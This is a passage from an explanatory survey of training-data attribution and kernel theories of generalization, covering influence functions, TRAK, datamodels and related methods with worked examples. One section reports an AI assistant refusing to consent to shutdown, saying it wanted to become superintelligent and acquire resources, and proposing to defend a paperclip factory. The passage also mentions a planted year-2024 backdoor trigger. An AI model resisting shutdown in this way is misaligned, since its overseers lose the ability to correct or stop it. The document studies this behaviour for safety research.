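Extrapolating even a linear target depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network in the NTK limit will learn such a target everywhere, given enough examples, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In principle, two well-chosen examples per dimension are enough, one on each side of the origin. In their experiments, errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when one coordinate was constant or when some took only negative values. They suggest that this is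 one reason spurious correlations do harm. If camels appear only in deserts in the training data, some combinations of features are missing, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The straight lines are weak evidence for a fixed kernel. Any finite ReLU network, including those fitted to x², eventually follows a straight line as its input moves further in one direction, even if its kernel changed a great deal in training. The kernel analysis also shows how quickly the network becomes linear and which training data make the slope correct.

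It also led to a useful rule for designing networks. Xu and colleagues considered graph neural networks, which repeatedly update each node of a graph from its neighbours, on the task of finding shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm adds the length of the connecting edge to each neighbour's distance and takes the smallest result. If the network's architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. If the architecture takes a sum instead, the trained part has to approximate the minimum, and a ReLU network should extrapolate that badly. Networks with the minimum built in did extrapolate better, so the forecast was good enough to choose between the two designs, though it required knowing the algorithm that the network should learn.

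### New combinations of familiar parts

Some unfamiliar inputs are close to the training data in every part and new only as a combination, such as a red circle for a model that has seen red squares and blue circles. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed kernels in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A model with such a kernel in effect has a value for each part and each combination of parts. Training gives no value to a combination that never occurs in the data. For a new pair of familiar parts, the output is therefore always a plain sum,

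f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

and this is true whatever function the model was supposed to learn.

That rules out some tasks. Suppose a model has to judge whether two items are equivalent, with a positive output for yes and a negative one for no. A and C belong to one group, D and F to another, and the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new. The outputs for (A, C) and (D, F) add up to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and so do the outputs for (A, F) and (D, C). The total should be positive for the equivalent pairs and negative for the others, so the model must get at least one pair wrong, whatever other pairs it was trained on. The model can still rank items, because it can give each one a score and subtract one score from the other, which lets it generalise from A > B and B > C to A > C.

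Tasks that a sum can solve may still go partly wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined a model that learns to add the values of two symbols. Its training set contains every pair with at least one symbol from a chosen group of p symbols. When the values average to zero, both overall and within the group, the model's answer to a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S measures how strongly the kernel represents each symbol on its own as opposed to the pair as a whole. S is at most 1/2. Below that, the model partly memorizes the training pairs and shrinks its answers to new ones. With S = 0.4 and training pairs that all contain a 0, p is 1 and m is 2/3, so the model answers 4 when asked to add 3 and 3. If the group is −1, 0 and 1, m rises to about 0.86 and the answer to 5.1.

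Lippl and Stachenfeld looked for the same effect in convolutional networks trained on pairs of MNIST digits, and in residual networks and Vision Transformers trained on pairs of small photographs. These are standard image models, and their kernels were free to change during training. The networks' outputs for new pairs were compressed towards zero, roughly in proportion to the correct sum. Larger training sets reduced the compression, as the formula implies. The formula also implies that it should not matter whether the new sums lie inside or outside the range of the training values. This mostly held, with one exception at p = 4.

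Another task produced a more worrying failure. A context signal determines which of two features decides the category, and the training data leave out every case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. In the remaining data, the context alone gives the right answer two thirds of the time. Depending on the kernel, the theoretical models got either all or none of the omitted cases right, and those that failed had relied on the context as a shortcut. The deep networks scored below chance on these cases, but above chance when the training data left out fewer combinations. Someone who knew the task's structure could have foreseen the risk and the direction of the errors from the training data alone.

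Lippl and Stachenfeld claim only qualitative agreement with deep networks and give no error bounds. Their tests on deep networks used addition and context, both of which a sum can solve. The impossibility result for equivalence has therefore been shown only for kernel models, and they expect that other ways of learning could avoid this limitation.

### What a forecaster has to know already

The formula of Canatar and colleagues requires the kernel, the target function and the new distribution. In the NTK limit the kernel is available before training, though finding its eigenfunctions takes a lot of computation for large datasets. The forecaster has to get the target and the new distribution from elsewhere. Anyone who has a sample of the new inputs with their correct answers could instead train the network and measure its error directly. But the formula gives the expected error before training,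 for any number of examples and any mix of inputs, so it is more useful for planning than for checking a finished model.

The formula also assumes that the correct answer to a given input stays the same. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, argues that changes in how correct answers relate to inputs are at least as important to study as changes in the inputs themselves. It cites evidence that they can be the more common problem in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. They can also increase error far more. In the two-kind example, suppose the proportions of A and B stay equal but the correct answers for B reverse sign. The model still produces 0.46 of the old pattern, and the expected error rises from 0.33 to about 2.19. The overlap matrix stays the same because the inputs have not changed, so we need to know the new target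 to calculate the new error.

In safety cases the target is often unknown. Digits have agreed labels, but nobody has a list of correct outputs for an AI system in circumstances its developers did not foresee. The training data do not determine those outputs either, just as the single example 1 → 2 did not determine whether the rule was doubling or x² + 1.

The new distribution is often just as hard to specify. A forecaster would already need prompts that stated the year as 2024 to compute a useful overlap matrix for the model with the 2024 trigger. In a deliberate attack, the attacker also decides how often the trigger appears. Since the forecast is an average, rare failures barely affect it. If one prompt in 100,000 produces a squared error of 4, it adds only 0.00004 to the expected error, however serious the consequences.

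Canatar and colleagues suggest extending their approach from a single test distribution to the worst case in a set of distributions. This extension would help a developer who knows roughly which conditions to expect but not in what proportions.

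## The view that attribution can predict the effect of changing the training data

The fixed-kernel theory forecasts error before training, while training data attribution predicts how a model would behave if its training data were changed. Its defenders regard this as prediction because anyone can remove the examples, retrain the model and compare the result with the estimate. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, judge attribution methods by such comparisons. They consider it unreliable to judge a method by whether its top-ranked examples seem relevant, since two images can look alike without one having much effect on how the network classifies the other. Ilyas and Engstrom compare the task to that of scaling laws, which forecast how well models would perform with more data and computation than anyone has yet used.

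The methods below use different ways to avoid retraining the network for every question, so they don't all estimate the same counterfactual.

### Influence functions

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Least squares gives w = 23/14, or about 1.643. We want to know what w would have been without the third point, using only the fitted line.

Statisticians have had a method for this since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Give the example in question, m, a weight v in the training loss, so that v = 1 means it is present as usual and v = 0 means it is absent. Training finds the parameters θ at which the gradient of the total loss is zero. If we change v by a small amount dv, the gradient changes by ∇Lₘ dv, where Lₘ is the loss on example m. The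 parameters then have to move until the gradient is zero again. Moving them by dθ changes the gradient by H dθ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The two changes must cancel:

H dθ + ∇Lₘ dv = 0, so dθ/dv = −H⁻¹ ∇Lₘ

Removing the example means lowering v by 1, so the parameters should change by about H⁻¹∇Lₘ. To get the effect on a query φ, we take the dot product with the query's own gradient:

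change in φ ≈ ∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇Lₘ

In the three-point example, with a loss of ½(wx − y)² per point, the Hessian is 1² + 2² + 3² = 14. The fitted line passes through 4.929 at x = 3, which is 1.071 too low, so the gradient of the third point's loss is −3 · 1.071 = −3.214. The estimated change in w from removing that point is −3.214/14 ≈ −0.230, which gives w ≈ 1.413. If we refit the line to the first two points, w is exactly 1.

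The calculation is correct, but the influence function assumes a constant slope. With weight v on the third point, the refitted value is w = (5 + 18v)/(5 + 9v). The slope of this curve is 0.23 at v = 1, and the influence function extends that slope to v = 0, where the true slope is 1.8. The third point accounts for 9 of the 14 units of curvature, so removing it reduces the Hessian from 14 to 5. For linear regression, dividing the estimate by one minus the example's share of the curvature corrects it exactly. Here that gives −0.230/(1 − 9/14) ≈ −0.643, so w comes out at 1. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, a single example's share is usually tiny and the correction hardly matters, but it can matter again when we remove a large group.

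The derivation also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a single bowl, and that training has reached the bottom. As Basu, Pope and Feizi point out in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), the formula requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. Deep networks don't meet this condition, and developers often stop training before the loss settles. The formula also uses the inverse of the Hessian, which may not exist for a deep network.

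Researchers therefore usually replace H with G + λI. G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, and the damping constant λ adds a little curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, report that this substitute tends to work well in practice.

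### Approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC

The matrix has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. For a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. Koh and Liang avoided forming it by using an iterative algorithm, LiSSA, which needs only the product of the matrix with a vector. According to Wang and colleagues, LiSSA can take thousands of iterations to converge and has to start again for each new query.

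EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the matrix small enough to handle. It first ignores curvature between parameters in different layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block would still have 10¹² entries. EK-FAC approximates the block as the Kronecker product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then adjusts the curvature along each direction these matrices define.

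For a fully connected network, this reduces the memory from the square of the number of parameters to roughly the number of parameters. The decomposition needs to be computed only once and can then be reused for every query. Most of the remaining computation is calculating a gradient for each training example to be scored, so searching the full training set takes another pass over all the data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that researchers have used influence functions to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

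EK-FAC's error does not shrink with more computation. Wang and colleagues address this with ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solution. In their experiments, ASTRA took hundreds of extra iterations and brought the scores closer to the results of retraining. However, a more accurate inverse Hessian can only improve the estimate of the slope. In the three-point example, the estimate was still 1.413 even though the Hessian was exact.

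### Differentiating through the training run

Influence functions consider only the end of training. Unrolled differentiation instead treats the entire run, from the first step to the last, as one long function of the example weights. Let r be the rate at which the current parameters change as we lower the weight of example m. In plain gradient descent with learning rate ε, each step updates it as follows:

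r_new = (I − εH) r_old + ε ∇Lₘ

where I is the identity matrix and H and ∇Lₘ take their values at the current parameters. The last term is the direct effect of the example losing some of its weight in this step. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which later training partly undoes wherever the loss curves upwards. When training uses random batches, the last term appears only in steps whose batch contains the example.

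If we train the three-point model long enough, r converges to ∇Lₘ/14 ≈ −0.230, which is the influence function again. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain assumptions that do not include convexity, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long training. This may explain why influence functions sometimes work on deep networks even though the usual derivation doesn't apply.

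**TracIn**, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, is much simpler. If we drop the curvature from the update rule, r is the sum of the example's gradients over the run, each multiplied by the learning rate. TracIn takes the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the learning rate, and adds them up. It needs no Hessian and only one gradient per example at each checkpoint. The result resembles Domingos's decomposition, because it measures how far the example's own updates pushed the query during the actual run.

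TracIn's score for an example isn't the same as the effect of leaving that example out. Without it, the other examples would have had different errors and changed the weights by different amounts, which TracIn ignores. In the three-point example, the fitted line never passes through the third point, so that point's gradient never reaches zero. Its TracIn-style score for the output at a fixed x therefore keeps growing with every training step, even after w has stopped changing. Other similarity methods compare gradients only at the end of training, or compare the network's internal representations of the inputs. These methods often select plausible-looking examples, but Park and colleagues class them as heuristics and found in tests that they predicted the results of retraining poorly.

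MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, keeps the curvature and computes the derivative exactly. It starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters and works backwards through the training steps, reloading the saved state and batch each time. At each step it records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the query through that step, and when it reaches the start of training it adds up the records. One backward pass scores every training example, but for only one query. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, three to five times as long as training the network.

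MAGIC requires a training procedure whose result changes smoothly with the weight given to each training example. With many standard procedures, a tiny change in one example's weight can change the result erratically. Ilyas and Engstrom often found a smoother variant, sometimes with considerable effort. A simpler solution is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then the scores cannot account for the data used in those steps.

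MAGIC's scores apply to one particular training run, but a developer who plans to train a new model from scratch may care more about the average output over many runs, or about how much the outputs vary. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal only modestly shifted the average output at a test input but sharply increased the variation between runs. A method that estimates only the average effect would give that point a low score.

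MAGIC's influence function is "exact" in that it gives the exact slope. Applied to the three-point model after long training, it would also predict w ≈ 1.413.

### Learning from retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) took a more direct approach in *Datamodels*, without derivatives with respect to the data. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data, recorded each network's output on a chosen input, and fitted a linear function that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. The function's coefficients are the attribution scores. They assumed that any one output depends on relatively few examples, so they penalised the size of the coefficients in a way that sets most of them to zero.

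For CIFAR-10 they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images. Each took 17 seconds on one processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day and finish in about a week. The same networks can be used for any number of queries, but training that many is infeasible for a model that takes a month to train.

A datamodel estimates the average output of networks newly trained on subsets like those used to fit it. The three-point example shows how the estimate can fail for other subsets. When the line is fitted to two of the points, its output at x = 10 is 10 without the third point, 19 without the second and 16.92 without the first. A datamodel without a constant term reproduces all three outputs exactly, with scores of 6.04, 3.96 and 12.96 for the first, second and third points. But for the full dataset it predicts the sum of the scores, 22.96, and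 the true output is 16.43. Real datamodels have a constant term and are fitted to far larger samples, but Ilyas and colleagues also found that datamodels fitted to different subset sizes were better at predicting the effects of different kinds of removal.

They nevertheless obtained good predictions for some non-random subsets. For 300 test images, they used datamodels to look for a small set of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify the test image. For about half of the test images, 250 or fewer were enough. When they retrained without the selected images, the network misclassified the test image in over 90 per cent of cases. They call such predictions "out-of-distribution", referring to the unusual choices of training data. The test images were ordinary ones from CIFAR-10.

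TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, is meant to get similar results from a handful of trained networks. It starts by treating the trained network as linear in its parameters near their final values. The network then behaves like a simple classifier whose input features are the network's gradients, or equivalently like a kernel machine with the tangent kernel at the end of training. Statisticians already have a good formula for how leaving out one training example affects such a classifier.

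*DsDm* (2024) explains that the formula would require inverting a matrix with one row per parameter. TRAK therefore first multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it to a much shorter list of numbers while approximately preserving the dot products between gradients. It then averages the results over several networks trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero. In Park and colleagues' experiments, TRAK matched datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

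TRAK's estimate is valid only if the final tangent kernel would have been much the same without the removed data. The leave-one-out formula also includes the correction that fixed the three-point estimate, but Park and colleagues dropped it because it made little difference in their tests. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors theoretically, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples. In this analysis, the leave-one-out approximation adds negligible error. Treating the network as linear adds substantial error, but highly influential examples still stand out, though compressing the gradients too much can hide them.

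### The linear datamodeling score

To compare such different methods, researchers need a common test, and Park and colleagues proposed the one that is now standard. Let τᵢ be the score of training example i for some query. For any subset S′ of the training data, the method's prediction is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

g(S′) = Σ τᵢ, over all examples i in S′

Researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, all the same size, train a network on each, and measure its output on the query. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured values. It is 1 if the prediction puts the subsets in the right order, about 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses the order. Researchers usually report the average over many queries. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training set, averaged the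 outputs of five networks trained on each half to reduce the effect of chance, and computed the score for 2,000 test examples.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predicted effects, so it can be perfect even when their sizes are badly wrong. Removing each point in turn from the three-point example gives these results.

| Point removed | Influence estimate of w | w after refitting |
|---|---|---|
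| (1, 1) | 1.689 | 1.692 |
| (2, 2) | 1.827 | 1.900 |
| (3, 6) | 1.413 | 1.000 |

The three subsets are in the same order in both columns, so the LDS over them is 1. The order is enough for choosing which example to drop, but not for deciding whether dropping it would bring an error below some limit.

Random subsets are also an easy case because they rarely leave out a whole group of similar examples. If 20 training examples teach the network the same trick, a random half of the data will contain about ten of them, and the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer deliberately removes the whole group.

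The effects of removing single examples don't generally add up either. If the training data contain the point (3, 6) twice, w is 1.783. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.140, but removing both lowers it by 0.783, because each copy partly makes up for the loss of the other. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) criticize additive scores for ignoring such interactions. They instead use the trained network's tangent kernel to calculate how much removing a whole group would increase the uncertainty about the query. This handles duplicates better, but the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the output would go up or down.

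### Queries outside the training distribution

The best argument for using attribution on unfamiliar inputs is that the gradient methods depend on the query only through its gradient, ∇φ. The derivation does not require the query to resemble the training data, so the query can be the average loss on a test set from a new distribution.

Suppose a hospital has a few hundred labelled scans from a new machine, enough to test a model but too few to train one. The model's developer could use the average loss on these scans as the query and score every scan in the original training set by its influence on that loss. The developer could then drop the harmful scans from the next training run or give them less weight. The scores would predict, before retraining, how this change affects performance on shifted data, and retraining would test the prediction. If the new scans have no labels, the query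 can be the model's output instead of its loss, but the scores then show only which training scans change the output, not which make it more accurate.

Averaging also makes this computationally feasible for MAGIC, because the average loss on the new scans is a single number and needs only one backward pass, however many scans there are. Separate scores for each scan would require one pass per scan. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) approximates these separate scores with less computation. A backward pass works on any weighted sum of queries (here, the losses on individual scans), so the method chooses a small number of informative combinations and runs one backward pass for each. It then adds a forward pass that measures how strongly each query is related to the result, and from these passes it estimates the scores for all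 queries.

There are two methods for choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover the scores themselves as closely as possible, so it gives more weight to queries with large scores. SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS and weights all queries equally. Using fewer backward passes lowers the LDS. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images with 1 per cent of the training data removed, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 with 50 backward passes, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC with all 500.

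However, a score calculated for a distant query may be inaccurate. In the three-point example, the estimate for w without the third point is 0.413 too high. The predicted output is therefore too high by 0.41 at x = 1, by 4.13 at x = 10 (14.13 instead of 10) and by 41 at x = 100. The error in w is the same each time, but its effect on the output grows with the distance from the data.

A defender can answer that the true effect grows just as fast. Removing the third point lowers the output at x = 10 by 6.43, and the estimated drop is 2.30, about 36 per cent of the true change. That percentage is the same at every x, so the estimate always has the right sign and always ranks the three points correctly. This holds only because the model has a single parameter. With many parameters, the estimate may be accurate in some directions in parameter space and poor in others, and the output on an unfamiliar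 input can depend mostly on the directions where the estimate is poor.

The damping constant λ strongly affects the estimate in directions that the training data hardly constrain, because the Hessian there is close to zero and its inverse is very large. Wang and colleagues found that these low-curvature directions are essential for good influence estimates, even on ordinary test data.

The six-neuron network of Guo and colleagues is an extreme case because its sixth neuron never fires on the training data, so the data provide no curvature for that neuron's output weight, a₆. An influence function correctly predicts that removing training examples would leave a₆ unchanged. But when it is used to predict the effect of adding a training example at x = 3, where the neuron does fire, the formula divides by λ alone in the direction of a₆, so halving λ doubles that part of the predicted effect.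 The developer chose λ, and the existing data don't indicate the right value.

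## The view that attribution of single outputs only explains them afterwards

Suppose an attribution method made no errors at all. A critic could still object that it only explains behaviour someone has already seen. The argument runs as follows:

1. Attribution methods score training examples for a particular query.
2. To write the query, someone needs an input, and usually also the model's output on it.
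3. If nobody has elicited a failure yet, nobody has the input and output for a query about it.
4. Attribution therefore cannot reveal that failure.

The scores do need a query, and the argument describes common practice well. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), researchers at the company usually start from something like the probability of a given response and then look for the training examples that influenced it most. It is debatable whether they have to start from a failure, and whether they can learn anything about one input from the scores for another.

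### Tracing a refusal to be shut down

The best-known case comes from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They studied four of Anthropic's language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion, the text that follows it, and they measured

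φ(θ) = log p(completion | prompt)

If a training sequence has an influence of 1, adding another copy of it to the training data should raise the natural logarithm of the completion's probability by about 1, which makes the completion about 2.7 times as probable.

One of the queries came from a conversation with an early AI assistant. The user told it that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. Grosse and colleagues searched for the training text that most increased the probability of this reply. They used EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian and scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), only a fraction of the training data.

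The results depended heavily on model size. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short strings with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The pattern was the same for a question about a girl selling clips to her friends. For the smallest model, an influential text was a legal document about the clips that hold up an elevator, while for the largest, the top texts worked through mathematical problems.

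In Grosse and colleagues' study, no single training sequence accounted for a reply. In one conversation, the assistant wrote that its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. The most relevant sequence they show for the largest model had an influence of 0.088, so adding another copy of it to the training data would make the reply only about 9 per cent more probable. Across the queries tested on the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences supplied between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence.

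### What the scores implied about other prompts

We cannot use these scores to predict whether a model would refuse a shutdown if someone asked in a different way, and we have to run the model to learn how often it refuses. Each score describes one completion to one prompt, and it estimates a change in probability, not the probability itself. A text that doubles the chance of a reply has an influence of about 0.69, whether the chance rises from one in a billion to two in a billion or from 30 to 60 per cent.

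The replies came from a larger model than the ones studied, an assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data after its general training, or pretraining). Grosse and colleagues analysed pretrained models, so they interpret the results as showing how a reply became part of a model's initial repertoire, not why the assistant chose it. They also did not check the scores by retraining, which would have taken too much computation. Instead, they compared the scores with the effect of a small adjustment to a trained model that changes the loss on one example while keeping the parameters and the other outputs close to where they were.

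Grosse and colleagues examined one kind of transfer between prompts. They translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and recalculated the influence of its top ten English sequences. In the smallest model, these sequences had almost no influence on the translated replies, but their influence grew with model size. In a talk on this work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) described the influence as equally strong across languages in the largest model. This would give a developer good reason to test a behaviour in several languages after finding it in one. But Grosse and colleagues had to write the translated queries before they could measure this influence.

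An explanation of one output can also suggest where similar outputs will occur. If the assistant resisted shutdown because it was imitating stories about AI, we would expect it to resist mainly when a prompt resembles those stories, whereas if it was planning, we would expect it to resist whenever a shutdown interfered with a goal. Grosse and colleagues favour imitation because the influential training texts were mostly fiction and articles about AI risk, and none concerned complex plans. They consider this only weak evidence against planning, since a model could learn to plan from many texts that each had little influence.

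Grosse mentions an observation that fits the imitation account. When asked to think like a superintelligent agent and plan the production of paperclips, the assistant proposed defending its factory against attempts to shut it down. Many of the influential texts were about a thought experiment in which an AI makes paperclips whatever harm that causes. When asked the same question about staplers, the assistant did not propose such a defence. Someone could have predicted this difference from the scores, but Grosse does not say that anyone did before trying it.

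### From a correct answer to an unknown failure

The strongest counterexample to this view began with an ordinary query, the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington". Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the most influential training sequences, a phrase about the first president consistently came before Washington's name. That order could simply have been more common in the training data, so they used invented facts to test whether the order itself mattered.

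One test used the fictional claim that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. The researchers wrote various training sentences about him and calculated how much each would raise the probability of his name after a prompt about Astrobia's first president. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and it stayed the same when they deleted the part about the presidency, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order had a similar effect in translations. A set of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on a query that asked for a Mandarin translation. With the order reversed, the influence was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

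These scores implied that a model trained on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president of Astrobia" would not learn to name Pfaff when asked who the first president was. Grosse and colleagues were cautious about this conclusion, because influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, and a model might generalize differently over a full training run. According to Grosse, other researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on invented facts stated in one order. When they tested it in the other order, the correct answer was no more probable than chance, a result they called the reversal curse.

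Attribution can therefore help to reveal a failure that nobody has elicited. The researchers started with a correct answer and found a wrong one on different prompts. They also did not need an output from the model, since no model had ever written about Zorald Pfaff and they supplied the completion themselves.

People still had to notice the pattern in the influence scores, suspect that word order was the cause and write sentences to test it. The scores gave someone a reason to ask the question in reverse, but anyone who had thought of doing so could have found the failure just by running a model. This is also only one success, and we can't judge how reliable the approach is without knowing how many similar hunches were wrong.

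### Queries without an observed failure

Researchers have several ways to write queries without waiting for a bad output. The simplest is to average over many prompts, for example by using the mean loss on a validation set, which Grosse and colleagues mention. A developer could take 10,000 ordinary prompts and use the average log-probability of a harmful reply as the query. But if only three of those prompts trigger a failure, they have just 0.03 per cent of the weight in the average, so the training examples behind the failure could easily go unnoticed.

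Scoring each prompt separately avoids this, and it takes less computation than one might expect because the gradient of a training sequence is the same for every query. Grosse and colleagues could therefore compute each gradient once and reuse it. They had to compress the query gradients to fit them in memory, and Grosse describes batches of about 50 queries, far fewer than 10,000.

The query can also be a concept instead of an output. *Concept Influence* uses an internal direction that represents the concept, and *Concept-TRAK* (2025) uses the concept's expected presence across generated images. The query then no longer depends on one prompt and one reply, but the developer usually has to name the concept first.

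More surprisingly, attribution can work before training has started. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied TRAK to models whose parameters were still random. These were logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST digits, and ResNet-9, a larger image classifier, on photographs of cats and dogs. For each model, TRAK scored 5,000 training images against 500 test images, and its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was consistently above 0, the level expected by chance.

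They also flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and used the scores to look for the wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, was above the chance level of 0.5. They tried averaging over up to 100 random networks, and using more improved the results. Influence functions and TracIn also beat chance but did worse than TRAK.

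In a related test, Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores from GPT-2, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning it on the WikiText-2 dataset. GPT-2 was already pretrained, so its parameters were not random before fine-tuning. Scores from the model before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, slightly better than the 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on only the highest-scoring 60 per cent of the data gave a lower loss than fine-tuning on a random selection, and the loss was similar whichever of the two models the scores came from.

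Zhang and colleagues suggest that even an untrained network's gradients point in directions that reduce the loss. The kernel view gives a more specific explanation, because TRAK's scores depend on the tangent kernel. If that kernel barely changed during training, the scores would be almost as good before training as after it.

This result undermines the critic's claim that attribution only explains outputs afterwards. A developer could write a reply that no model has given, score the candidate training data for its effect on that reply, and remove the worst examples before training. The predictions would be rough, since an LDS of 0.18 is low. The method might also miss the most interesting influences. In the study by Grosse and colleagues, the smallest model's scores for the shutdown reply mostly reflected shared words, and only larger models' scores linked the reply to stories about survival.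 An untrained language model has not learned such themes, so its scores are unlikely to reflect them.

Attribution can even be used without naming the behaviour in advance. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) clusters a matrix of similarities between sampled test prompts and training examples for the OLMo language models, and a person can then inspect the clusters for unwanted behaviour. It computes the similarities from the models' internal activations, but influence scores could be used instead. A similar approach searches for the target of a data-poisoning attack by looking for inputs with outlying influence scores.

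### What a set of prompts leaves out

The argument is still right that attribution needs a query. The query can concern a correct answer, a made-up reply or a large sample of ordinary prompts, not just a known failure. But somebody has to choose the inputs, and this limits what the scores can reveal.

A sample can be too small to include a rare failure. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a prompt, and raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 300,000 prompts. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary users never write, even a larger sample of their prompts won't include it.

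Influence scores are linear in the query's gradient. If the gradient for a new prompt is a weighted sum of the gradients for tested prompts, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. The score matrix then already contains the information, but we need the new prompt to find the weights. If part of the new gradient lies outside the span of the tested gradients, the existing scores can miss how training examples affect the new output.

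In Guo and colleagues' six-neuron network, for instance, a new training example at x = 3 could change the sixth neuron considerably. But that neuron does not fire below x = 2, so the scores for queries in that range would not reflect the change.

Using the training examples themselves as queries partly solves this problem for planted behaviour. In Hubinger's experiment, the training data included the prompts with the year 2024, so this method would have covered the trigger even if no tester had thought of it. It does not help with failures on inputs that appear in neither the training data nor the tests. For those, researchers have to find a pattern in the scores for familiar prompts, guess what it implies for unfamiliar ones and then run a model to check the guess, as Grosse and colleagues did with word order.

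## Does the kernel stay fixed while a network learns?

The formula of Canatar and colleagues for error on shifted data applies to a network only if training leaves its kernel roughly as it was. Researchers call such training lazy. The parameters move so little that the network behaves like its linearization, the model we get by extending the slopes at the starting parameters θ₀ in a straight line:

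f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in θ, though usually not in x, and its tangent kernel never changes. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the kernel changes during training, so two inputs with similar gradients at the start may have quite different gradients at the end.

### What makes training lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced laziness to the scale of a model's output. They compared two effects of a small training step, the fraction by which the loss falls and the fraction by which the gradients change. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the gradients change. For squared error, this happens whenever the following number is far below 1:

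ρ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature of f in θ) / (size of the gradient of f)²

The model f(x) = s(w² − 1)x has one parameter, w, which starts at 1. To fit one example with input 1 and target 1, training has to raise w² from 1 to 1 + 1/s. The tangent kernel, 4s²w²xx′, grows in proportion to w². If s is 1, w² reaches 2 and the kernel doubles. If s is 100, w² reaches 1.01 and the kernel grows by 1 per cent. Here ρ equals 1/(2s), which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

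Both trained models output x, because with a single parameter the kernel can only change in size. In a network with many parameters, the kernel can also change in shape, so that some features count for more than before when we compare two inputs. This can alter predictions. For example, Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions of the smaller network, but when they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell.

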